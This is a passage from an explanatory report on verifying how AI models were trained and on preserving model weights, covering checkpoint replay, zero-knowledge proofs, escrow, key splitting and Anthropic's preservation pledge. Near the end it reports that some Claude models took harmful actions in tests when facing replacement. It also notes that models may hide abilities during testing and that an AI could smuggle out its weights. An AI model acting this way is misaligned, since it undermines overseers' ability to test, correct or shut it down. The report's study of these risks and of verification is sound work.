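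The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test can check whether they have the expected distribution. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after about seven training steps for one network and a single step for another. If the run started from an existing model, the developer must also supply that model's proof. This matters for commercial models because they go through several rounds of training after the first. If the proof for any round is missing, the verifier can't establish where the final weights came from.

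Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. It picks the largest moves in each pass through the data, since a faked record is most likely to contain big jumps there. For each one it loads the earlier checkpoint, *W*ₜ, repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data, and compares its own result, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ, with the checkpoint in the record. It accepts the stretch if

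distance(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that it has chosen in advance.

The tolerance is necessary because the two results will rarely be identical. Computers round after every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a chip that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may not add them in the same order each time. The differences start tiny, but every later step builds on them. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on small image-recognition networks, using a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller network, the error was about 0.001 after one step and 0.955 after a complete run. A verifier who honestly repeated the whole run would end up with weights almost as far from the original as those of an independently trained model.

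Short intervals between checkpoints avoid this problem. The error stayed well below 1 with one checkpoint per pass through the data (390 steps in these experiments). Jia and colleagues also tried software settings that remove some of the randomness. For the smaller network, these settings reduced the error over a full run to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They made no difference for the larger network.

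The tolerance also gives a dishonest developer some freedom. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may be close enough to the verifier's result to pass. Comparing distances therefore can't establish that one particular training history produced the weights. Researchers later found ways to make false records pass the original checks, and the defences proposed since then are supported by experiments but have no proof of security.

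### Which data went in

Unlike a company that wants to prove ownership, a regulator has to deal with a developer that did train the model, has the true training record, and may be willing to spend more than the run cost to produce a false record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call the verification task proof-of-training-data. The verifier should, with high probability, accept a true account of the training data and reject a substantially false one.

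Their first tool prevents the developer from choosing a convenient starting point or data order. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and derives a seed from the results:

*seed* = H( H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*d*ₙ) ‖ *r* ).

The random number *r* lets the developer repeat an experiment with a different seed. A public procedure turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one letter in the dataset, the seed changes and the data come out in a completely different order. The checkpoints from the real run will then no longer match that order.

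To see whether they fit, the verifier can use a peculiarity of language models. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text a little better than comparable texts it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on text *d*,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model with weights *W* predicts a text. If the transcript is honest, *M* should jump at the checkpoint that follows the training on *d*. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of texts, which is much cheaper than training it.

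They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words and parts of words). They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 stretches. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to expose made-up checkpoints and to tell stretches trained on all their data from stretches with as little as 5% missing. These tests took 1.3% as much computation as the training run. Repeating a stretch would add another 5.6%.

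The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which texts to try. Choi and colleagues simulated undeclared data by adding either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code to a single stretch of training. The test found nothing unusual, but the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring stretches, and repeating the suspicious stretch confirmed that something was wrong.

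The method would miss a modest addition to a few stretches of the training run or a small direct edit to the weights, and either might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data and the developer can't fix the order beforehand. This is a serious gap, since developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of what their best models can do.

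The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and weights. To reduce the hardware needed, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask the developer to repeat a chosen stretch of training on the developer's own machines, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then choose a shorter stretch within that one, and the process would repeat until the remaining stretch is short enough to check independently.

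### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody but the developer has to handle the data or the weights. For each training step, the developer commits to the starting weights, the batch of data and the resulting weights. It then proves that applying the training procedure to the starting weights and the batch produces the resulting weights. The proof has to cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how each weight contributed to the errors, and the adjustment of the weights. Proofs for successive steps link together because each step starts with the weights the previous step produced.

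To build such a proof, the developer translates the calculation into a very large set of equations between whole numbers and shows that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. This takes far more computation than the calculation itself. Balan and colleagues report that VeriML, an early system, needed 16.7 seconds to prove a calculation that normally takes 1.5 seconds, even though it proves only a random sample of steps and the network was a small one that recognises handwritten digits. They also note that such proofs generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

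In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues extended the approach to complete training runs of practical, though small, models. In their system, ZKAudit, the developer first publishes commitments to its dataset and final weights, with a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. Anyone can later propose a question about the data or the model, such as whether the dataset contains a certain copyrighted work, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct for the committed dataset and weights.

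An audit with ZKAudit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation model and $108 for an image classifier. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Precision matters especially in training because each adjustment to a weight is small and can be lost in rounding. ZKAudit rounds to the nearest value instead of always rounding down, which improved accuracy by up to 11%. It keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect tampering with the training data that happened before the developer committed to the data.

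By late 2026, researchers could prove individual fine-tuning steps for much larger models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review VeriLoRA, which proves training steps that change only a small adapter. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take 1.4 to 2.9 days to prove on one GPU, plus a few minutes to commit to the weights. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the proofs for all steps into a single certificate.

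A factor of a thousand may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning job, but not for pre-training, where the run can cost $100 million. Memory is another obstacle, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues give 2.9 TB for one adapter step on a model with 7 billion weights. The computation fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

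### Proving sampled steps of a very large run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a developer could keep the cost down by proving only small random parts of a run. Baker and colleagues had put the cost of proving a whole run at roughly 500,000 times that of training. The new proposal uses a zkVM, a program that runs other programs and produces a zero-knowledge proof of the result:

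1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers its dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain. Devices that the auditor has installed on the network hash the traffic between machines.
3. When part of the chain is final, the auditor picks a step and some positions in the calculation at random.
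4. The developer loads the stored weights for that step and repeats the calculation on its own chips.
5. The zkVM proves that the numbers from this repetition match the published roots, and that the selected results are correct.

The network devices guard against a developer publishing consistent records of a calculation that never took place. The chance that random sampling misses an error follows the same formula as for checking blocks of a file. Checking 4,605 random positions leaves a chance of at most about 10⁻²⁰ of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the results.

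Earlier proof systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The zkVM would check each selected multiplication and addition under the rounding rules of BF16 and FP32, the number formats the chips use in training. This works only if repeating a step gives exactly the same bits, so the developer has to make its chips add numbers in a fixed order. Doing so also removes the need for a tolerance when comparing results.

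Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. Exact repeatability would raise the training cost by 1.6% to 8.2%, a range they measured with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Hashing would add another 0.5% to 1.5%. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, but most checks would cover much less than a step. About 10,600 checks, ten of them covering complete steps, would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

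Some rules can be verified with far fewer checks. Suppose a developer secretly trains on α times as much data as it declared. Each random check of the input data has a 1/α chance of landing on declared data, so *Q* checks detect the excess with probability 1 − α^(−*Q*). Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared amount, and 49 checks give the same chance for an excess of 10%.

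Most of these figures are estimates, and the proposal depends on solving thirteen open problems. As of June 2026, nobody had demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of a complete language-model training step in the chips' own number formats, even for a model with only a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider such a demonstration their riskiest milestone and would have to redesign the protocol if it proved impossible. They hope to have a working prototype in about three years.

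The design also covers only part of how developers train their best models. It does not yet handle reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The network devices cannot monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine. A run of this size would also probably have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning, and a single such error looks just like deliberate tampering.

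Other approaches are no closer to settling the problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses "optimistic" methods, which accept a result unless someone challenges it, in which case they repeat only the disputed part. It lists as an open research question which of these methods could check training efficiently.

### Training on hardware that vouches for the run

Secure hardware can record what goes into a training job and what comes out, so nobody has to repeat or prove the calculation. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a prototype of such a system from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security. AICert uses the trusted platform module, a security chip on the motherboards of most servers.

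When the server starts, it records hashes of its firmware, start-up program and important system files in the module, so any change to them can be detected. After training, the module signs a statement that links the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the resulting weights. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the statement. The statement gives a verifier the most direct evidence of the weights' origin. Because nobody repeats the run, the check does not need to allow for rounding differences. It also works for training methods that are hard to retrace.

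The prototype falls far short of what a commercial training run would need. It handles only fine-tuning, runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and uses only data that are publicly available online. At the time of publication, no outside party had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned data or models. A large run would need valid statements from thousands of machines. The verifier would also have to trust the hardware's makers, which a rival state may be unwilling to do.

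### How often to commit

Frequent checkpoints make a run easier to check but take up more storage. The table assumes a run of 100,000 steps and a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, which makes each checkpoint 810 GB. It also assumes that 10% of the run did not happen as declared, and that repeating a false stretch always exposes it. The third column shows how much of the run a verifier would have to repeat, in randomly chosen stretches, for a 99% chance of finding at least one false stretch.

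| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Share of the run to repeat | Longest stretch between commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | 0.81 TB | No partial check possible | The whole run |
| Every 1,000 steps | 81 TB | 36% | 1,000 steps |
| Every 100 steps | 810 TB | 4.3% | 100 steps |
| Every step | 81,000 TB | 0.044% | 1 step |

The verifier needs to check roughly 40 stretches of training in each case, so shorter stretches mean much less work, but storage grows as quickly as the work shrinks. Actual storage would be several times higher than these figures, because resuming training also requires the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight.

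Commitments take up far less space than checkpoints. The roots of 100,000 checkpoints take up only 3.2 MB, so a developer could commit at every step and keep only every thousandth checkpoint. If training is exactly repeatable, the developer can recreate a missing checkpoint from the last one it kept. But each request would require rerunning 500 steps on average, so 44 requests would require rerunning the equivalent of 22% of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by keeping the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 TB, and letting the auditor make requests during training. If the auditor waits until training ends, the developer would still have to rerun steps to recreate most earlier checkpoints.

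In a 100-day run where 1,000 steps take a day, a developer could use that day to train on some undeclared data, or edit the weights slightly, and still arrive at a checkpoint within the verifier's tolerance. Commitment dates help somewhat. If commitments normally arrive every 24 hours and one takes 40, the verifier knows where to look. If training is exactly repeatable and the developer commits to every step, the developer can't make such changes undetected in any step that the auditor checks in full, but could still make a brief change in steps that nobody checks.

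In the example with 100,000 chips, the four chips that inspectors examine would contain about twelve random snapshots from the past 30 days, about six of them from the large run. That is too few to retrace the training, so the developer's own checkpoints are still necessary, but the developer cannot choose which moments the snapshots will require it to explain.

Snapshots can also reveal models that the developer does not disclose. A developer could copy a committed checkpoint and train the copy on forbidden data without logging it. Even a close check of the declared run would not reveal the copy, but inspectors who read snapshots from the chips could find it if the training took place on chips they monitor.

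## Depositing weights with a custodian, or proving that they are kept

If the developer deletes the weights or refuses to show them, a commitment leaves the verifier with no model to test. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust that would license training data to developers, says that if only the developer has access to the final weights, the trust can do little to verify that the deployed model is the one it approved.

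The developer can give a copy of the weights to a custodian, or it can keep them to itself and regularly prove that it still has them. The custodian's copy is much more useful for testing, but it gives thieves a second target.

### Escrow for ordinary software

Businesses have used software escrow for decades. A bank that relies on a program from a small supplier may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to repair the program. The supplier therefore deposits the program's human-readable source code with an escrow agent. A contract between the three lists the events that entitle the bank to the code, usually insolvency or a failure to maintain the program. When the bank reports such an event, the agent tells the supplier, which has a fixed period to object. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or a court decides.

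A common failure is a deposit that is outdated or incomplete when someone needs it. Escrow agents therefore offer several levels of checking, from comparing the files with a list to building the program from the deposit and running it.

Some escrow agents now accept AI models. One of them, Codekeeper, says on its sales page *What is AI escrow* that a complete deposit includes weights, version histories and training data. The service is for businesses that have built on another company's model and would lose months of work on fine-tuning and prompts if that company failed.

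In software escrow, a customer such as a bank wants the code so that it can keep using the program. A regulator verifying an AI model usually only needs to query it, and receiving the weights would create a new risk. A software supplier also has little to gain from a faulty deposit, whereas an AI developer that expects an investigation might prefer to deposit weights that don't run.

### Making and checking a deposit

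Weights don't run by themselves. To reproduce the model's behaviour, the custodian needs:

- the weights, with any adapters, in the precision that the developer serves
- the tokenizer
- the inference code, which loads the weights and computes the outputs, with the exact versions of all the libraries it uses
- the settings and system prompts, plus any safety classifiers if the verifier wants to test the whole service
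- the signed manifest and the secret key for its salts

Inference code is awkward to deposit because code that serves millions of users is full of the developer's technical know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, points out that a developer's know-how, unlike its weights, is spread across source code, documents and people, and that leaks could erode its lead. A developer could instead deposit a simpler, slower program that computes the same thing, since a custodian with a few thousand test questions doesn't need speed. Somebody would have to check that the simpler program gives equivalent answers.

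The custodian can check a deposit in five steps:

1. The developer commits to the manifest and logs its root.
2. The custodian hashes the files it has received, recomputes the root and compares the two.
3. It installs the model on a clean machine with no network connection, using only the deposited files. Missing libraries and undocumented steps come to light here.
4. It gives the model prompts that the verifier has already sent to the public service, and compares the answers, with some allowance for rounding.
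5. It signs a dated receipt that contains the root and sends it to both sides.

A test run of a model with 810 GB of weights would need at least 11 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or two typical servers. The custodian should repeat the run every year or two, because disks fail and old code may not work on new machines. The fourth step would show if the developer had deposited the wrong model, but the developer could still deposit the public model and use a different one internally.

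### Who may open it, and when

The parties have to agree in advance on who can ask for access, on what grounds, and how much access they get. The most limited form of access is a test on the custodian's premises, from which the verifier takes away only the answers. Researchers could also examine the weights on site. A full release to a regulator or the public should require much stronger grounds, because nobody can take back a copy once it has spread.

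In the made-up case of the model that gave dangerous help in September, the auditor would ask the custodian to repeat the March tests. The developer should hear about the request but have no veto, since a veto would leave the auditor no better off than if it had asked the developer directly. The objection period used in software escrow would also be too long if the model were still giving users dangerous help. One solution is to allow tests immediately and keep the objection procedure for wider access.

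A developer can also deposit the exact model it serves and name a date or condition for publishing it. Once the model is public, anyone can compare it with the original commitment and repeat the safety tests that the developer reported at launch. This prospect gives the developer a reason to report its tests honestly, although the public may wait years to find out whether it did. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers.

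A fixed publication date is easy to enforce, but the model may still be dangerous when that date arrives. A better condition might be that publicly available models already match the deposited one on every risk that developers track, so that publishing it adds little danger. Somebody has to judge when that is true, preferably not the developer, which may want to delay publication.

### Keeping up with updates

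A developer that released a new 810 GB version every week would deposit 42 TB a year. Storing that much data would cost a few thousand dollars a year, a trivial amount for such a company. Moving it safely is harder. The stricter recommendations in RAND (2024), an influential study of how to protect weights, call for several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy, and for hardware that limits all network traffic leaving the protected machines to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a single deposit over the network would take 20 years, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives to the custodian.

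The developer probably doesn't need to deposit every version. It can log a root for each one and deposit only major releases in full. Prompts, settings and adapters are small enough to send each time. For versions between major releases, the developer could keep every file for, say, 90 days, while the custodian picks a few at random for deposit. The developer couldn't predict which ones would be picked, so it would have to keep them all.

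The developer should not have to wait for the custodian's receipt before releasing a model, because that would delay urgent safety fixes. It can commit to the weights before the release and deposit them a few days later.

### A plain copy or an encrypted one

The simplest deposit is an unencrypted copy. The custodian can check it, run it and open it at any time without help. But a dishonest employee could copy it, and the custodian could use the model for its own purposes without anyone noticing. RAND lists only two things that someone needs to abuse stolen weights, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, and a working escrow deposit includes the architecture.

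Encryption makes theft harder. The custodian keeps the encrypted file and a second organization keeps the key, so a thief has to steal from both. Either organization can also block access by refusing to cooperate or by losing its part. The parties can safely store copies of the encrypted file in several places, but they have to guard the key far more carefully.

If a deposit will be encrypted, the parties also need to check it first, because a custodian that receives only encrypted data can't tell a model from random numbers, and the hash of an encrypted file doesn't match the hash of the original. They can run the five checks on a machine that both have inspected. That machine then generates a key, encrypts the files, hashes the encrypted version for the receipt, and erases the originals.

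### Splitting the key among five holders

With a split key, no single keyholder can open the deposit or block it. The standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve. Suppose that any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The machine that creates the key *s* picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives holder number *x* the value

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² (mod *p*),

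where *p* is a prime number and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. A real key has 256 bits and needs a prime of about that size, but small numbers work the same way. Take *p* = 97, *s* = 42, *a* = 7 and *b* = 11:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 7 + 11 = 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 42 + 14 + 44 = 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 42 + 21 + 99 = 162 | 65 |
| 4 | 42 + 28 + 176 = 246 | 52 |
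| 5 | 42 + 35 + 275 = 352 | 61 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, and the key is its value at *x* = 0. For holders 1, 2 and 3, that value is 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). This gives 180 − 9 + 65 = 236, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97, so the key is 42. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key, exactly one curve passes through both of their shares.

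The number of shares required is a compromise between theft and obstruction. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share to a thief and, separately, a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help when needed. If the holders fail independently, the chances are:

| Shares needed | Thief gets enough shares | Too few holders help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
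| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Real holders are not independent. Five agencies of one government may all obey the same order, and one attack may compromise five organizations that use the same software. A domestic scheme might divide the shares among the developer, a regulator, an auditor, a university and a foreign safety institute. Two rival states could hold two shares each and give the fifth to a neutral country, which could then help either side open the deposit. If each state insists on a veto, opening the deposit can require a key from each, and each state can split its key among its own agencies.

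The holders should record a hash of each share at the start, so that a holder who later supplies a false share can be identified. The method does not protect the weights once the holders have combined their shares, because whoever runs the combining machine then has the whole key. That machine should therefore only run the agreed tests and then erase everything.

The parties could split the model instead of the key. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a proposal to give each party a different part of the weights. This seems riskier, since RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous abilities. Another option is to split every weight into shares that are useless individually and have the parties compute the model's answers together. They would never have to assemble the model, but the computation would take far longer than normal.

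### A sealed machine at the developer's site

The copy can stay in the developer's building, in a sealed machine that runs a computation only when both the developer and the verifier have approved it. Since the developer already has the weights, this adds little risk of theft. The developer can't alter the copy, and neither side can use it secretly. But the developer can switch off the power or lock the verifier out, and might do so in a serious dispute. The verifier would notice, but couldn't test the model.

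*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial of joint control by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They placed Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer. Each side could approve or deny every computation, Anthropic never saw the questions, and the institute never saw the weights. Once the model and questions were in place, the test took under two hours. The trial covered only a single evaluation, and long-term custody would also require the machine to withstand an owner with years to try to break into it.

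Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose hardware that might be strong enough. Their secure weight module would store a model and run it inside one tamper-resistant device, with no operating system and only a few permitted operations. Its main purpose is to prevent theft, but they suggest it could also support international agreements about where and how states use models. The complete device is probably several years from production. Specialist firms estimate that protection against tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop.

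Someone would have to hold the module's keys. In today's secure processors, the hardware's maker holds them by default, but Gekker and colleagues think the module may need a different arrangement. If one state's chip company held the keys, another state would have little reason to trust the seal. The design also includes memory that can be written only once, so frequent updates would be awkward. Even a perfect seal can't prevent someone from training a copy on the model's answers, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem.

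The table compares the four forms, counting only risks that the deposit adds to those at the developer.

| Form | Who could steal the weights | Who could block access | Who could misuse the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | Custodian's staff, or anyone who breaks in | Custodian | Custodian, unnoticed |
| Encrypted copy, key elsewhere | Custodian and keyholder together, or a thief who robs both | Either of them | The two together, or whoever runs the opened copy |
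| Key split 3 of 5 | Any three holders who also get the encrypted file | Any three holders, or everyone who stores the file | Three holders together, or whoever runs the opened copy |
| Sealed machine at the developer | Someone who defeats the seal, or the hardware's maker | Developer or verifier | Both sides together, or someone who defeats the controls |

### The risk of another copy

Escrow conflicts with standard advice on protecting weights. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. From Level 2 upward, developers keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because a thief who finds one badly guarded copy can ignore the defences around the others. Level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, bars third-party services from accessing the weights and lets at most 20 people copy them. Level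 5, meant for the most determined attacks by the most capable states, excludes any system for recovering lost keys, which would seem to rule out some forms of key escrow.

Model weights have also leaked through outsiders before. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, came after the developer had given copies to outside users.

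A custodian would therefore need security at least as good as the developer's. At Level 3, that includes a security team of at least two dozen people, far more than most escrow companies are likely to employ for the purpose. But a deposit is easier to guard than a model that serves customers over the internet, because the custodian can keep encrypted drives in a vault and start up an isolated machine a few times a year.

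RAND considered Level 5 unattainable in 2024 but had changed its view by August 2026. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for Level 5 sites that run trained models, and concludes that developers or governments can build them now with proven technology. The sites would have strict internal partitions and one-way data links. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most commercial work, but a custodian that runs occasional tests could accept most of these limits. The custodian would have to plan early, because nobody can add such protections to an ordinary building at short notice.

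The number of sites also affects monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to a few locations, with security that another party can verify, because this may be the only practical way to monitor all use of a model. A custodian's vault adds a location for inspectors to watch, which a sealed machine in the developer's data centre avoids.

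### Who could be the custodian, and who holds closed weights now

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have deposited closed weights with an independent custodian for verification. Developers do let other organizations hold or host their models for business reasons.

The nearest commercial precedent is Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many companies. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon's Bedrock team owns a separate account for each model provider in each region, which the provider cannot enter. After a provider delivers a model, Amazon copies the provider's inference and training software into that account. Amazon used to call something similar an escrow account, according to older documentation quoted in a support-forum answer, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*. But Amazon holds the models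 to serve customers and has no duty to test them for a regulator. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it would be a poor independent custodian of Anthropic's models.

Government laboratories have hosted closed models too. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on the machine, which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Although the purpose was scientific research for national security, the deployment suggests that a developer will install a closed model in a well-guarded government facility if it has a good enough reason.

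A government laboratory could probably protect a deposit better than a commercial escrow agent, but its government might be tempted to use the model for spying or weapons research. Foreign states would also have little confidence in the laboratory. An escrow agent has more experience with contracts and fewer uses for the model, but it may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Splitting the decryption key among custodians reduces dependence on any one of them and lets the organization with the best security store the file without being able to read it.

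### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

A developer may also promise to preserve weights without giving them to anyone. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed it as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. The Decoder reports that the pledge also appears in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have.

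Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving model weights. Some users value particular old models, and researchers want to compare them with new ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make retirement less concerning to them. Most speculatively, the models might have interests of their own that count morally.

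Keeping the files is much cheaper than keeping the models in service, because the cost of service rises roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic therefore still retires models, but so far it has kept one available after retirement. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

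Outsiders can see that Opus 3 still works, but for a model that nobody can use, they have only Anthropic's word that the file exists. The promise also ends if the company does, which is the risk that leads businesses to use software escrow.

### Proof of retrievability

Cryptographers introduced proofs of retrievability in 2007 for customers who store large files with a company they don't entirely trust. Here the developer stores the file, and an outsider wants to know that it is still complete. The procedure has five steps:

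1. The developer adds redundancy with an error-correcting code, so that any 90% of the resulting blocks are enough to rebuild the file. A 1 TB file grows to about 1.11 TB.
2. An auditor with access to the file computes a short tag for each block, using a secret key. The developer stores the tags with the blocks.
3. At each check, the verifier picks some blocks at random and a random multiplier for each.
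4. The developer multiplies each chosen block by its multiplier and adds up the results. It does the same with the tags and sends back both sums.
5. The verifier uses the auditor's key to test whether the sums match.

The code in the first step protects against small losses. Without it, a developer could lose a single important block and still pass almost every check. The code makes the file repairable as long as no more than 10% of the blocks are missing. If more are missing, the spot-check formula shows that checking 44 random blocks gives a 99% chance of detecting the loss, and checking 200 leaves less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing it.

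The tags make the answer short. Treat block *i* as a number *m*ᵢ. The auditor's key consists of a secret number α and a secret function *F* that gives a random-looking number for each position. The tag is

*t*ᵢ = *F*(*i*) + α*m*ᵢ (mod *p*).

With multipliers *c*ᵢ, the developer returns *M* = Σ *c*ᵢ*m*ᵢ and *T* = Σ *c*ᵢ*t*ᵢ, and the verifier accepts if

*T* = Σ *c*ᵢ*F*(*i*) + α*M* (mod *p*).

A developer that has lost the blocks can't invent a matching pair without knowing α and *F*, so the auditor has to keep the key secret from the developer.

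A real block is too long for one number, so the software treats it as a list of numbers. With 4 KiB blocks of 128 numbers each, the tags add less than 1% to the file, and an answer takes about 4 KB however many blocks the verifier checks. Monthly answers over thirty years would reveal at most 1.5 MB of information about the weights, and extra random numbers can hide even that. Another version replaces the shared secret with digital signatures, so anyone can check the answers. The multipliers and block numbers can then come from a public source of randomness.

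Under a 2026 proposal to apply this to Anthropic's promise, Anthropic would register a fingerprint of each model when it archives the file, then regularly publish a proof that it still has the file. The proposal's estimate for storing a model of several terabytes is a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. That thirty-year total is 0.01% of the cost of training a $100 million model.

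The proposal describes the method as strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. That is true of the risk of theft from a custodian, and it is a strong argument for the method when the developer has promised only to keep the weights. But a proof doesn't give the verifier a model to run, so if the developer refuses to let anyone test an old model, the proofs confirm only that it could have allowed the test. They also can't guarantee that the developer will keep the file after the latest check, and they stop if the company closes.

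A developer could also register a worthless file, such as a terabyte of zeros, and prove for thirty years that it still holds that file. The proposal acknowledges this and relies on an outside auditor to confirm that the file is a real model. Auditors who already examine models for safety could check this on the same visit. It is harder to show that the file is the model the public used, especially years later, when the only evidence may be the developer's own records and some old conversations. Registering the fingerprint on the day of release would make this easier.

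### Weights that perhaps nobody should keep

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the promise itself. Häggström accepts that Anthropic's reasons together make a considerable case, except for the hope of preventing harmful behaviour by models that face replacement. Häggström argues that if people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed that AI.

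The main objection is that a model may turn out to be dangerous after its release. Tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do, and users of earlier models kept discovering new abilities for months. Suppose Anthropic learns that a model already in use is extremely good at designing biological weapons. It would have to shut the model down quickly, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because criminals could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. Anthropic should then break its promise to keep them. Häggström thinks this situation is plausible enough that the company shouldn't have made the promise.

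A reader replied that the developer could move such a model to a maximum-security site with no network connection. Researchers there could study how the dangerous behaviour arose, and the site would delete the weights on a fixed date. This answers much of the objection, if such a site exists when the developer needs it. Immediate deletion would also destroy evidence. If the model had already helped someone cause harm, investigators would want to test it, and the developer might want it gone for its own reasons.

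For that reason, the developer probably shouldn't decide alone. A preservation promise could include an exception for dangerous models and let an outside body decide when it applies. Anthropic's published promise has no such exception. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the holders could also destroy the deposit without finding every copy of the encrypted file, because if any three of them erase their shares, the remaining two can never open it.

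A developer can prove that it has a file, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has deleted every copy. If Anthropic announced that it had destroyed a dangerous model, outsiders would have to trust the company or search its machines.

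## Secure hardware that attests which weights are loaded

A developer can publish a hash of a model's weights, deposit a copy with a custodian and still serve users a different model. Anthropic acknowledges in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that users cannot currently check whether a response came from the model the developer names or a secret substitute. Attestation offers a way to check. The server's processor signs a statement about the software it has started, that software hashes the weights it loads, and a verifier compares the hash with the developer's commitment.

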